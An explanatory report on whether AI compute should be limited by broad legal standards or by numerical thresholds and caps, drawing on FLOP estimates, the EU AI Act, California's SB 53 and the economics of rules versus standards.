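# Limiting the Use of AI Compute by Principle or by Number

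## What does it mean to limit AI compute by a principle or by a number?

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. Since 2023, the United States and the European Union have both set compute thresholds in laws or executive orders, mostly to identify developers who must submit reports and run safety tests. Some proposals would also forbid the largest uses. A limit on compute can be stated as a principle or as a number. A principle-based limit, which lawyers call a standard, states a broad aim, such as "acceptable" or "safe" use, and leaves whoever later applies it to decide what that means. A quantitative limit sets a measurable number in advance.

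Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 100 billion parameters (the numerical values a model adjusts as it learns) on 16.7 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that make up its training text). One country bans "training on a scale that endangers the public", and its neighbour bans training that uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Both bans are hypothetical, but the EU attaches milder consequences to training above the same figure.

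Under the numerical ban, the developer can check whether the run is allowed with one multiplication before training starts. The run comes to 1.002 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the limit, and cutting the training text by 1 per cent brings it under. An inspector needs to know how many chips ran, for how long and how hard. A judge has to determine the total and perhaps rule on which operations count towards it. None of them needs to decide whether the model is dangerous. This makes the ban easy to apply, but it also means that the ban forbids the full run and allows the trimmed one, though the two models would be practically the same. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) makes the general point that most risks vary continuously, while thresholds set discrete boundaries.

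Under the principle, the multiplication settles very little. The developer has to guess how an official will later judge the danger of a model that does not exist yet. According to the law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, nobody can reliably determine a model's capabilities until after training. The inspector needs access to the model itself but has no standard test to run on it, so two competent inspectors may disagree. Most of the work falls to the judge, who must decide what "endangers" means, possibly for the first time.

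A judge applying a principle can, however, reach cases that fall below a compute threshold. The same article describes MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool that researchers repurposed to find the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, and it belongs to a class of specialised models far too small to meet a 10^25 threshold. A judge applying a principle can also take compute into account. For example, a court asking whether a developer took reasonable care could treat a very large training run as evidence that harm was foreseeable.

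### Operations, chip-hours and capacity

A limit has to fix a unit, because "compute" covers several quantities. The number 10^25 counts operations performed, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's performance, in operations per second, is then more like the car's speed. The usual shortcut for the operations in a training run is

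C ≈ 6ND

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. It goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), a study of how a model's error falls as its size, data and compute grow. For each token the model first makes a prediction (the forward pass), at a cost of about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Software then works out how far each parameter contributed to the error (the backward pass), which costs about twice as much. Two and four make six. For the company above:

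6 × (100 × 10^9) × (16.7 × 10^12) ≈ 1.002 × 10^25 FLOP

The shortcut leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to the text before it. That computation is small only when the model's internal width is greater than about a twelfth of the length of text it processes at once. The shortcut also assumes that every parameter is used for every token. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model in which one component runs only once per chunk of tokens, so the model's developers counted the operations per token directly.

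Developers can also calculate the same total from chip-hours. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models let them multiply the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. The guidelines' example for the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, assumes a peak of 989 trillion operations per second and 50 per cent utilisation. At that rate, the company's run needs about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for a little over 23 days.

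Capacity held refers to the chips at someone's disposal, whether or not they are busy. Analysts express it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance. The conversion is rough. *Hyperscalers control most compute*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares chips by their top speed at low numerical precision and warns that real usefulness depends on the workload. A limit on capacity also works differently from a limit on operations, because it slows a project without ruling it out, unless the limit also covers time. With 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, the company could still complete its run, but it would take about 235 days.

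The number is less precise than it looks, because providers have to estimate their compute. The Commission asks for an estimate that is accurate, in the provider's best judgement, to within 30 per cent. For the run above, an estimate of 7.8 × 10^24 would be within that margin but well below the limit. The total also depends on what is counted. The Commission includes compute used to generate private synthetic training data, even samples the developer discarded, but excludes failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model from which the new one learns. It considers an exhaustive list infeasible, so it uses a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Applying the number therefore also means applying a small standard, which matters a good deal to a developer close to the limit but little to one at a tenth of it or ten times it.

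All of this concerns training, in which a developer sets the parameters. Running the finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, requires only the forward pass, about 2N operations per token. The 100-billion-parameter model would therefore use as much compute on inference as on training once it had processed some 50 trillion tokens, three times its training text. A popular product can process that many. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute in 2025 was split roughly equally between inference and research and development. The research and development share was higher in 2024, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of it went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. A limit on the size of a training run doesn't restrict most of this compute use. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveys existing regimes with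 training-compute thresholds and finds none that attaches a duty to inference.

### Thresholds and caps

How a limit is worded is separate from what happens to someone who exceeds it, but discussions of compute often confuse the two. A threshold is a number above which extra duties apply, and a developer who accepts the duties may cross it. A cap is a number above which the law forbids the activity or requires permission first. A vaguely worded principle can also impose either a duty or a ban.

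Writers in the field use "threshold" for both. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how states might halt dangerous AI development, has a chapter on "pause thresholds", which this report calls caps. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise describes proposals for a top tier beyond which development would be banned, with a few exceptions such as work by a multinational safety consortium. One American bill of 2024 combined the two devices. It would have required developers of smaller models to register and run benchmarks, and developers of larger models to get a permit before training.

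| | Going past it brings extra duties | Going past it means stopping or getting permission |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Threshold: the EU's 10^25 FLOP, above which developers must notify, test and report | Cap: the pause line in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* |
| Principle | The EU's power to designate a model with "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those of the most advanced models | The invented ban on "training on a scale that endangers the public" |

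Both entries in the left-hand column come from the same article of the EU AI Act, so a legislator can use both a principle and a number. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that the Act leaves "equivalent" impact undefined and has the Commission decide using criteria that include the number of users and the quality of the training data. They also note that a developer above the number may argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The number therefore only creates a presumption, which a judgement can overturn.

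The example in the bottom right-hand cell is invented because no law in force fits there. The nearest, the Act, prohibits certain AI practices, but it defines them by what the system does, regardless of the compute used. Evidence from the left-hand column is also a poor guide to the right-hand one. A company that files reports above a threshold gives up very little, so its compliance is weak evidence that it would abandon a profitable training run to stay within a cap.

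### Three ways to compare limits

Verifiability is how reliably an outsider can tell whether someone kept to a limit. In principle, compute does well on this because cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour. An inspector who sees an invoice for 5.6 million H100-hours can estimate that the customer used roughly 10^25 operations, without seeing the customer's code. In practice, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), regulators in the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check that the figures are right or that developers disclosed every run.

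Predictability is how well a user can tell, before acting, whether someone will judge the act a breach. At the planning stage, the company with its 16.7 trillion tokens had a clear answer under the number but only a lawyer's opinion under the principle. Developers plan large runs carefully because they cost so much, so the figures a number-based limit requires usually exist months before anyone needs them.

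Flexibility is how well a limit keeps serving its purpose, without being rewritten, as technology and cases change. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the limit, and then improves it with better prompting, tools and fine-tuning (a short further round of training on chosen examples). Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such methods can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. The finished model could therefore match one trained with more compute than the limit allows, and a numerical limit would still permit it. The EU lets the Commission amend its number without a new act of parliament, but that is still rewriting the limit, only faster. An official applying a principle could prohibit the model based on what it can do. But an official under pressure from a large company could also read "endangers" narrowly and allow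 it. Whether flexibility tightens or relaxes a limit depends on who interprets the words and what that person is in a position to refuse.

### The large users, and the case for limiting compute

A handful of developers have the most to lose from a limit. Epoch AI gives median estimates for December 2025 of 1.74 million H100-equivalents in use at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, about 1 million at Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million at SpaceXAI. The ranges are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. At the utilisation assumed above, OpenAI's whole fleet could perform 10^25 operations in a little over three hours, if its engineers could use all of it for one job.

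AI developers often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies, which makes them cloud customers alongside thousands of smaller firms and some foreign ones. A drafter therefore has to decide whether a limit binds the company that runs the computation or the company that owns the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings alone at about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. The five developers together used about 6.1 million, somewhat over a third of the 16 million in operation worldwide that Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* takes as its reference case. A limit that bound only these developers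 would leave most of the world's AI compute outside it.

States also use compute. The United States, China and Russia have long run supercomputing programmes, and the US, the UK and the EU now fund public computing facilities for AI. A state also writes the limits that apply on its territory, so it may end up judging its own use, while under a treaty a rival would inspect that use.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is easier to regulate than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms at almost no cost once they are public, and talent is hard to measure and, in a free society, harder to restrict. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and their owner can switch off a user's access to them. Large installations also need buildings and power supplies that are difficult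 to hide. Very few firms can make the most advanced chips, so governments can intervene at a small number of places.

Heim and Koessler make the fullest case for counting training operations in particular. A developer can estimate the count before training begins, and a cloud company can confirm it without seeing trade secrets. Because the count rises with cost (they estimate that a 10^25 run takes about $7 million of rented computing, assuming optimistic prices), a limit based on it spares universities and small firms. The count is also hard to game. A developer can train a model to score badly on a particular test, but a developer who cuts training compute while using the same methods gets a weaker model, which is what the regulator wanted.

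That case depends entirely on a correlation between compute and danger, which involves three steps. More compute goes with lower loss (a measure of a model's prediction error). Lower loss tends to go with greater capability at real tasks, though sometimes in jumps. Greater capability tends to go with greater risk, though that depends heavily on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. The first step is the strongest and the last is the weakest. Heim and Koessler themselves call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, and they accept that it would become a worse one if algorithms came to matter more or if training no longer determined most of what a model can do. They expected any such change to be gradual. In 2024 Hooker, a critic they respond to, already doubted that the proxy was good enough. This is an empirical dispute that evidence from newer models can test.

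They therefore argue that a crude measure should trigger only requirements that are inexpensive and easy to reverse. A compute number should be a first filter that picks out models for closer testing, and those tests should determine what the developer must do. They allow an exception for numbers so high that they affect only a few very rich companies. This argument supports thresholds, but a cap would need compute to be a much more reliable proxy, because an error would stop a harmless project's training run instead of just adding paperwork.

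## When does a vague standard restrain a user better than a number, in theory?

Lawyers and economists have compared rules with standards for decades, and most of their arguments carry over to compute. The best-known economic treatment, Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguishes the two by whether their content is set before anyone acts, as with a rule, or afterwards, when a court or an official decides whether what someone did was acceptable. A ban on driving above 55 miles per hour is a rule, while a ban on driving too fast for the conditions, roughly what Montana had for a few years in the 1990s, is a standard.

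Kaplow treated a law's level of detail as separate from the choice between a rule and a standard. Simple rules can forbid harmless acts and allow harmful ones, as the invented 10^25 ban did when it stopped the full run and permitted the trimmed one. People often raise this as an objection to rules in general, but legislators could write a detailed rule with one number for general models, another for biology models and a list of exemptions. A judge could also apply a standard crudely, by looking only at the size of the run. Legislators seldom write detailed rules because finding out in advance what to put in them costs money.

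Kaplow's cost comparison follows from this. A rule is cheaper overall when

n × s > d

where n is the number of cases the law governs, s is the saving per case from having the answer ready, and d is the extra cost of working the answer out beforehand. The cases include every act that someone has to check against the law, most of which never reach a court, so the saving includes what users would have spent on legal advice. Millions of people drive on similar roads every day, so it pays to settle the speed limit once. Where each case is unusual and few like it will follow, it is cheaper to wait and see which cases come up.

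Large training runs look like the second kind of case. Only a handful of developers carry them out, and the runs differ in purpose, data and method, so a number that suits one may suit another badly. Suppose that settling on a good number costs $50 million more than agreeing on the word "acceptable", and that it saves $2 million per run in advice, testing and litigation. The savings would cover the extra cost after 25 runs, or two and a half years if five developers each did two runs a year. These figures are invented, but they show that a number can be worth its cost even with few users. The saving per run could be large, because checking a number takes one multiplication while judging a model's danger takes months of expert work. How long the number lasts matters as much, since legislators pay the drafting cost again each time technical change forces them to revise it.

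The administrative costs are also small compared with what is at stake in the runs themselves. Saving $20 million in drafting would be an odd reason to choose a standard that then fails to stop a dangerous run worth $2 billion to the developer. Kaplow's framework covers behaviour as well as costs. Under it, people are more likely to act in line with a rule whose requirements they can learn cheaply than with a standard whose content is decided later. Large AI developers can easily afford legal advice, but their lawyers cannot look up what a standard requires before anyone has decided it.

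### When judgement comes too late

A standard that courts apply after the event restrains a developer because the developer expects to pay for any harm it causes. This fails if the harm is larger than anything the developer could pay. Suppose a run has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and the developer has $100 billion in assets. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is at most 1 per cent of its assets, or $1 billion. It will go ahead with the run if it earns $2 billion, even though the expected harm is five times the gain. If the harm is also irreversible, a later judgement against the company cannot repair it.

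This is the main theoretical reason to prefer a number for compute, but it supports checking runs before they happen, and the wording of the law matters only because it makes that check easier or harder. A cap that officials enforce with fines two years later has the same weakness as a standard applied afterward. Officials can also apply a standard in advance, by requiring each developer to get approval before training. With ten large runs a year, an agency could examine each one, though it could never do the same for drivers.

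An official who approves training runs in advance cannot test the finished model, and so must rely on evidence such as the planned compute, the training data and how similar models turned out. Compute is the easiest of these to measure, so an approval system based on a broad standard may still rely heavily on a number. The official could, however, refuse a small run whose purpose looked dangerous.

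### Why uncertainty can push either way

Richard Craswell and John Calfee showed that a vague law can be weak, but can also scare companies away from lawful conduct. Lawyers often point to the second effect. Craswell and Calfee discussed the legal side in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and returned to the topic in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986). The mathematics is in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

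In their model a firm chooses how much of a risky activity to carry out, which they call x. More activity brings the firm a larger benefit B(x) but imposes a larger cost L(x) on everyone else. A court will later decide how much was permissible. The firm doesn't know where the court will draw the line, but it knows the odds, and F(x) is the probability that the line will fall below x, which makes the firm liable. A liable firm pays for all the harm. Its expected profit is then

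B(x) − F(x)L(x)

Let x* be the level that is best for society as a whole. Calfee and Craswell worked out whether a firm at x* would want to do slightly more or slightly less, which depends on the sign of

[1 − F(x*)]L′(x*) − F′(x*)L(x*)

L′ is the additional harm from slightly more activity, and F′ is the additional chance of liability. The firm does too much if the result is positive and holds back more than society needs if it is negative.

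The term before the minus sign is the firm's incentive to do more. Doing slightly more would cause some additional harm, and there is a chance of 1 − F that the court clears the firm and others bear that harm. The term after the minus sign is the deterrent, because doing slightly more also makes the firm slightly more likely to be liable for everything, including the harm it would have caused anyway. These two effects can balance only by luck. Calfee and Craswell also found that firms may overcomply even when courts are right on average, with possible rulings spread evenly around the best level.

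A legislator who wants a vague standard to restrain anyone needs a substantial penalty even for narrow breaches. If a liable firm pays only for the harm beyond what the court would have allowed, it pays almost nothing for a slight breach. In the model, the deterrent term then disappears and the firm always does too much.

The deterrent also depends on F′, the slope, so a vague law restrains a firm only if behaving better noticeably improves its chances of avoiding a penalty. There is some reason to expect this in practice, since *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) points out that regulators with limited resources may concentrate on the most egregious violations, which are easier to prove and may bring larger penalties. But if AI developers came to believe that rulings on "acceptable" compute use depended mostly on which officials were in office, they would have little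 reason to cut back, because even halving a run would do little to protect them.

### A developer choosing between three runs

Suppose a developer can choose one of three training runs. The smallest would earn it $1.0 billion, the middle one $1.8 billion and the largest $2.4 billion. The law forbids "unacceptable" use of compute, and the developer's lawyers estimate the chance that officials will discover the run and judge it unacceptable at 5 per cent for the smallest, 20 per cent for the middle one and 60 per cent for the largest. A developer found in breach pays a fixed penalty. A neighbouring country instead caps runs at the middle size, and its officials catch 90 per cent of larger ones. All the figures are invented. The table gives the developer's expected profit in billions of dollars, which is the run's earnings minus the penalty multiplied by the chance of paying it.

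| Limit and penalty | Smallest run | Middle run | Largest run | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, $1bn | 0.95 | 1.60 | 1.80 | Largest |
| Standard, $5bn | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.60 | Middle |
| Standard, $10bn | 0.50 | −0.20 | −3.60 | Smallest |
| Cap, $1bn | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.50 | Middle |
| Cap, $5bn | 1.00 | 1.80 | −2.10 | Middle |
| Cap, $10bn | 1.00 | 1.80 | −6.60 | Middle |

Under the standard, the developer's choice depends heavily on the penalty. It picks the middle run only if the penalty is between $1.5 billion and about $5.3 billion, and at $5 billion the middle run is worth only $50 million more than the next-best option. Under the cap, any penalty above about $0.7 billion leads to the same choice, because a developer that stays within the cap faces no risk of a penalty. A higher penalty therefore makes the largest run less attractive without making the middle one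 worse.

If the middle run is harmless, the standard with a $10 billion penalty costs the developer $0.8 billion in gains without making anyone safer. If only the smallest run is safe, that standard does better than the cap, which permits the middle run however large the penalty is. A vague standard can therefore restrain a large user more than a number does, but only if the penalty is large compared with the gains and legislators have set the number too high.

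Legislators can't find the right penalty simply by raising it. Traditional deterrence theory recommends dividing the harm by the probability of punishment. Suppose the three runs do $0.5 billion, $1.2 billion and $2.5 billion of harm to other people. The middle run is best for society, with a net benefit of $0.6 billion. The traditional formula gives a penalty of 1.2 ÷ 0.2, or $6 billion, which leads the developer to choose the smallest run instead. For a fixed fine, Calfee and Craswell recommend dividing the *additional* harm by the *additional* probability of punishment. Moving from the smallest run to the middle one adds $0.7 billion of harm and raises the probability of punishment by 15 percentage points. That gives a penalty of about $4.7 billion, and the developer chooses the middle run. No legislature is likely to know these quantities for a training run with any accuracy.

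#### What drives the result

The vague standard restrains the developer mainly because the chance of punishment rises with the size of the run. If that chance were 20 per cent for every run, the developer would pick the largest one at all three penalties. The lawyers' estimates also matter, because the developer responds to the odds it believes in. A company convinced that no official would dare to condemn its flagship model will act on that belief, at least until the first ruling.

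Large companies can also influence how likely officials are to condemn a run. Suppose lobbying, public pressure and good lawyers cut that chance from 60 to 30 per cent for the largest run. With a $5 billion penalty, the run goes from an expected loss of $0.6 billion to an expected profit of $0.9 billion, which is now more than the middle run's. A cap is less exposed to pressure in individual cases because officials have less to decide. But a company can still lobby legislators for a higher cap, which would apply to all its later runs.

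The example also assumes modest gains from the largest run, but the winner of a race between developers might earn far more. If the largest run were worth $10 billion, the developer would choose it under the standard at all three penalties. The developer would obey the cap only if the penalty were $10 billion, so the cap does slightly better here. Either kind of limit needs penalties in proportion to what the user stands to gain.

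The developer in the example is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about the average outcome. Managers who fear a ruling that could end their careers would choose smaller runs at lower penalties than this developer would, so a vague standard would restrain them more than the table suggests. Managers at a start-up that will go bankrupt unless its next model succeeds might have the opposite attitude to risk.

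The cap can fail when detection is poor, because the developer stays within it only if the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the $0.6 billion it would gain by breaking it. Officials therefore have to catch more than 60 per cent of oversized runs if the penalty is $1 billion, more than 12 per cent if it is $5 billion, and more than 6 per cent if it is $10 billion.

Poor detection usually weakens a standard too, because officials can't condemn a run they never hear about. If detection under the standard fell by half, all three chances of punishment would halve, and the developer facing a $10 billion penalty would choose the middle run instead of the smallest. A standard could still restrain a developer better than a number if the developer could hide its chip-hours but not its finished product, which it has to show to customers. Officials who can judge the product by what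 it does would then catch a run that an inspector counting operations had missed.

The cap also does not restrain a run that becomes more dangerous without becoming larger. Suppose better fine-tuning raised the middle run's chance of being condemned from 20 to 60 per cent. A developer facing a $5 billion penalty under the standard would switch to the smallest run, while a developer under the cap would lawfully go ahead with the middle one.

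*Probabilistic Compliance*, a law article that sets aside the usual theory of optimal deterrence, finds that less legal uncertainty tends to lead firms to take more compliant positions, and that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. The second finding is a reason to doubt that an undefined standard would restrain large compute users, because these companies can buy more legal advice than almost anyone else.

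Advance approval changes the incentives again. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* finds that greater legal uncertainty usually leaves firms worse off if regulators target serious breaches or increase the penalty with the size of the breach. But risk-neutral firms benefit from uncertainty if they act only after a cautious regulator has approved, because they are never penalized for guessing wrong. An AI developer that applies honestly for approval to use compute therefore doesn't have to weigh the risk of a penalty, and the outcome depends almost entirely on how careful the regulator is.

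### How principles turn into rules

In the models above, the official's judgement is a probability. Julia Black, a professor of law at the London School of Economics, studied how regulators reach such judgements in practice. Her *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008) is mainly about the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, which relied on eleven broad principles alongside several thousand pages of detailed rules.

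Black compares a rule that firms must execute all orders of under 10,000 securities within one business day with a principle that they must treat customers fairly. The rule is clear, but a firm can combine several orders to escape it, and some customers would be better off if the firm waited. The principle is harder to evade because it states the aim directly. A developer can escape a compute limit much as the firm escapes the rule, by splitting or trimming a training run to stay under it.

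Her best example of what a principle can do is a case against Citigroup. Five of its traders in London built a program that placed sell orders for a German government bond on several European markets at once. They sold €12.9 billion of government bonds within seconds and bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices, which disrupted markets for days. No rule forbade this, because nobody had thought of it. The FSA fined the bank £4 million and took back its £9.96 million profit under two principles, one about care and diligence and the other about responsible management.

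The case shows that a regulator can use a broad principle against a very large firm, but it is less impressive as deterrence. The £9.96 million was the bank's own profit from the trades, so getting caught left it only £4 million worse off than if it had never made them. A risk-neutral bank that expected to lose £4 million if caught and keep £9.96 million otherwise would be deterred only if it thought the chance of punishment was above about 71 per cent. The trades were easy to detect because they caused chaos in public markets, whereas a training run inside a company's own data centre is much less visible.

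Principles also tend to become more specific over time, as firms ask what a word like "fairly" means and the regulator answers. On AIM, the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies, the written rules set no minimum for the proportion of shares a company must offer to the public, but in practice the exchange expected at least 10 per cent. People in that market knew the figure, so the principle was reasonably predictable for them, but an outsider reading the rules would have missed it. Black concludes that certainty depends more on whether regulators and firms share an understanding of the words than on how precise the words are.

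Something similar could easily happen with compute. An official who has to decide whether dozens of runs are "acceptable" will want a shortcut, and operations are the obvious thing to count. The standard would then contain an unwritten number. That number would help developers who talk to the official regularly, but a new entrant or a foreign inspector would have no way to check it.

Published guidance can reduce this problem. Under the FSA's system of "confirmed guidance", trade associations wrote interpretations and the regulator endorsed them. A firm that followed the guidance could use it as a defence, but the FSA would not punish a firm merely for departing from it. Similar guidance for compute might treat runs below some number as acceptable and leave larger ones to individual judgement. Small users would then have most of the predictability of a rule. Guidance can also go wrong, as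 it did when the FSA explained itself in so many speeches and policy papers that compliance staff searched every speech for hints of a change.

Enforcement also pushes principles toward detailed rules. According to Black, principles-based regulation won't survive if the regulator punishes every infraction, because firms will demand detailed rules to protect themselves. In the three-run example, a standard restrained the developer only with penalties of billions of dollars, and penalties that large would give the developer a strong reason to demand a number. A vague standard with heavy penalties may therefore work for a while, but it's probably unstable. With light penalties, it may last longer but restrain developers less.

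Black's alternative is responsive enforcement, in which the regulator starts by negotiating and moves to harsher sanctions only if the firm fails to comply. She cites the legal scholar Robert Baldwin for the view that negotiation, which principles make easier, suits firms that are well informed and willing to comply. Bright-line rules suit firms that are badly informed and unwilling, since an inspector can simply tell them what to do. The hard case for AI is a developer that fits neither description because it understands the risks better than the regulator does but has a large financial incentive to carry on.

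The approach then depends heavily on the regulator, whose staff need the skill to argue with a company's experts about what a principle requires and enough political support to say no to them. Black warns that regulators may interpret principles timidly where that support is weak. Firms must also be willing to do more than the minimum and trust the regulator to apply the principles predictably. Black calls trust the ultimate paradox of the approach, because principles can help to build trust but don't work unless it already exists.

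Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, wrote that principles-based regulation had taken "a severe battering" in the financial crisis, but that detailed rules had hardly done better. The crisis is therefore poor evidence that numbers would have restrained the banks where principles failed.

### Principles first, rules later

The most direct application of this literature to advanced AI is *From Principles to Rules*, a handbook chapter by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024). They treat principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum and ask policymakers to choose a point on it for each requirement. They also ask how specific the requirement should be at most, and who should specify it. The second question matters because if a legislature chooses a broad principle, a regulator, an outside body or the developer itself will have to supply the details later.

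Schuett and colleagues give criteria for choosing between rules and principles, most of which are familiar from Kaplow and Black. Specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and make more sense when the regulator doesn't know which behaviour would best serve its aim. Schuett and colleagues work through nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security controls and misuse monitoring. The right level of detail can differ between such requirements and change over time.

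The chapter recommends that policymakers begin by requiring developers of frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable ones available, to follow high-level principles. Regulators and third parties should closely oversee how developers follow them, and governments should urgently build up regulatory capacity. The requirements should probably become more like rules as knowledge improves, though the chapter allows that legislators could write some as rules from the start.

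Schuett and colleagues list the assumptions behind this sequence. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that the regulator has limited expertise and information but can assess a company's practices better than it can write detailed rules. Finally, they assume that developers can cope with uncertainty and that their incentives don't match the public interest. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

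The assumptions fit a requirement to test models better than they fit a limit on compute. Nobody yet knows the best way to test a model for dangerous capabilities, so a detailed protocol written today could force developers to keep using a bad test. The method of counting compute is largely settled, but legislators don't know where to set the limit. A principle lets them delay that choice, but it doesn't help the official who has to judge next month's training run decide where the limit should be.

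The mismatch in incentives also makes oversight more important. If developers gain from reading "acceptable" generously and regulators know less than they do, a principle is easiest to stretch in its early years. Schuett and colleagues propose close supervision and rapid hiring in response, and their sequence is reasonable if a government can correct the mistakes made in the meantime. A government that fears an irreversible mistake from the next few very large runs has a stronger case for using their exception and setting a number for those runs at the start, while leaving smaller ones to the principle.

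## Do the compute numbers now in law limit anyone?

The best-known compute numbers, in the EU AI Act and California's law on frontier AI, are thresholds. A developer that crosses one has to test, report and publish more, but can then continue. The numbers closest to caps are in American export controls, which require companies to get a licence before supplying large amounts of computing power to certain foreign customers. None of these numbers restricts how much compute OpenAI, Google or Anthropic can use in the United States.

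### The EU's presumption of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". A model falls into this group mainly if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Deciding this takes judgement, but the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that figure or of learning that it will.

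The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack. It doesn't need permission to train or release anything. It estimates its own compute, although the Commission can demand documents.

A provider can contest the presumption by submitting arguments with its notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The burden is on the provider, and the Commission decides. Contesting the presumption should get easier over time, because the model is judged against the most advanced models, which keep advancing while the threshold stays the same. If the largest models use 10^27 FLOP, a provider slightly above 10^25 has used about 1 per cent as much and can plausibly argue that its model isn't in their class. But the provider still has to prepare that case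 and the Commission has to assess it, which is work that a numerical threshold is supposed to avoid.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute than the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in the Act's annex include the model's size, training data, benchmark results and reach. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The company in the earlier example, which trimmed its training text by 1 per cent to stay under 10^25, would therefore avoid the automatic notification, but the Commission could still designate its model. A provider whose model has been designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

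To change the number itself, the Commission adopts a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

The Commission's guidelines set a second, lower figure of 10^23 FLOP. They treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than that and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The figure is only indicative, so a model above it that does one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, can still fall outside the category. Crossing it brings lighter duties, mainly technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

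The Act lets the Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where it considers this necessary. This power is the closest the Act comes to a ban, and it is not tied to a compute number. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, no more than the developer in the earlier three-run example stood to gain by exceeding a cap. So even if the EU turned its threshold into a cap, a fine of this size would not reliably deter such a developer.

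### American thresholds

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the first working compute threshold was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It required developers to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to include the results of their safety tests. Owners of any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed, also had to report its existence and location. All of these thresholds were for reporting, and President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

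California then became the main source of American compute thresholds. In 2024 its governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but in 2025 he signed another, SB 53. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains or starts to train a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. If it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks.

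Compute determines whether the law applies, and revenue determines how much of it applies. Neither test stops a developer from carrying out a training run. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

Legislators narrowed the bill as it moved through the legislature. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). They also removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Instead, the state's technology department recommends changes each year, but only the legislature can make them, so California's number is harder to change than the EU's.

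New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same two tests, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois' legislature passed a third measure of this type, SB 315. While that bill was awaiting the governor's signature, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the three measures with a federal draft, the Great American AI Act. Among other differences, it found that the federal draft added a revenue test to the basic category of "frontier developer". Under the state measures, a start-up with hardly any income can enter that category if its training run is large enough.

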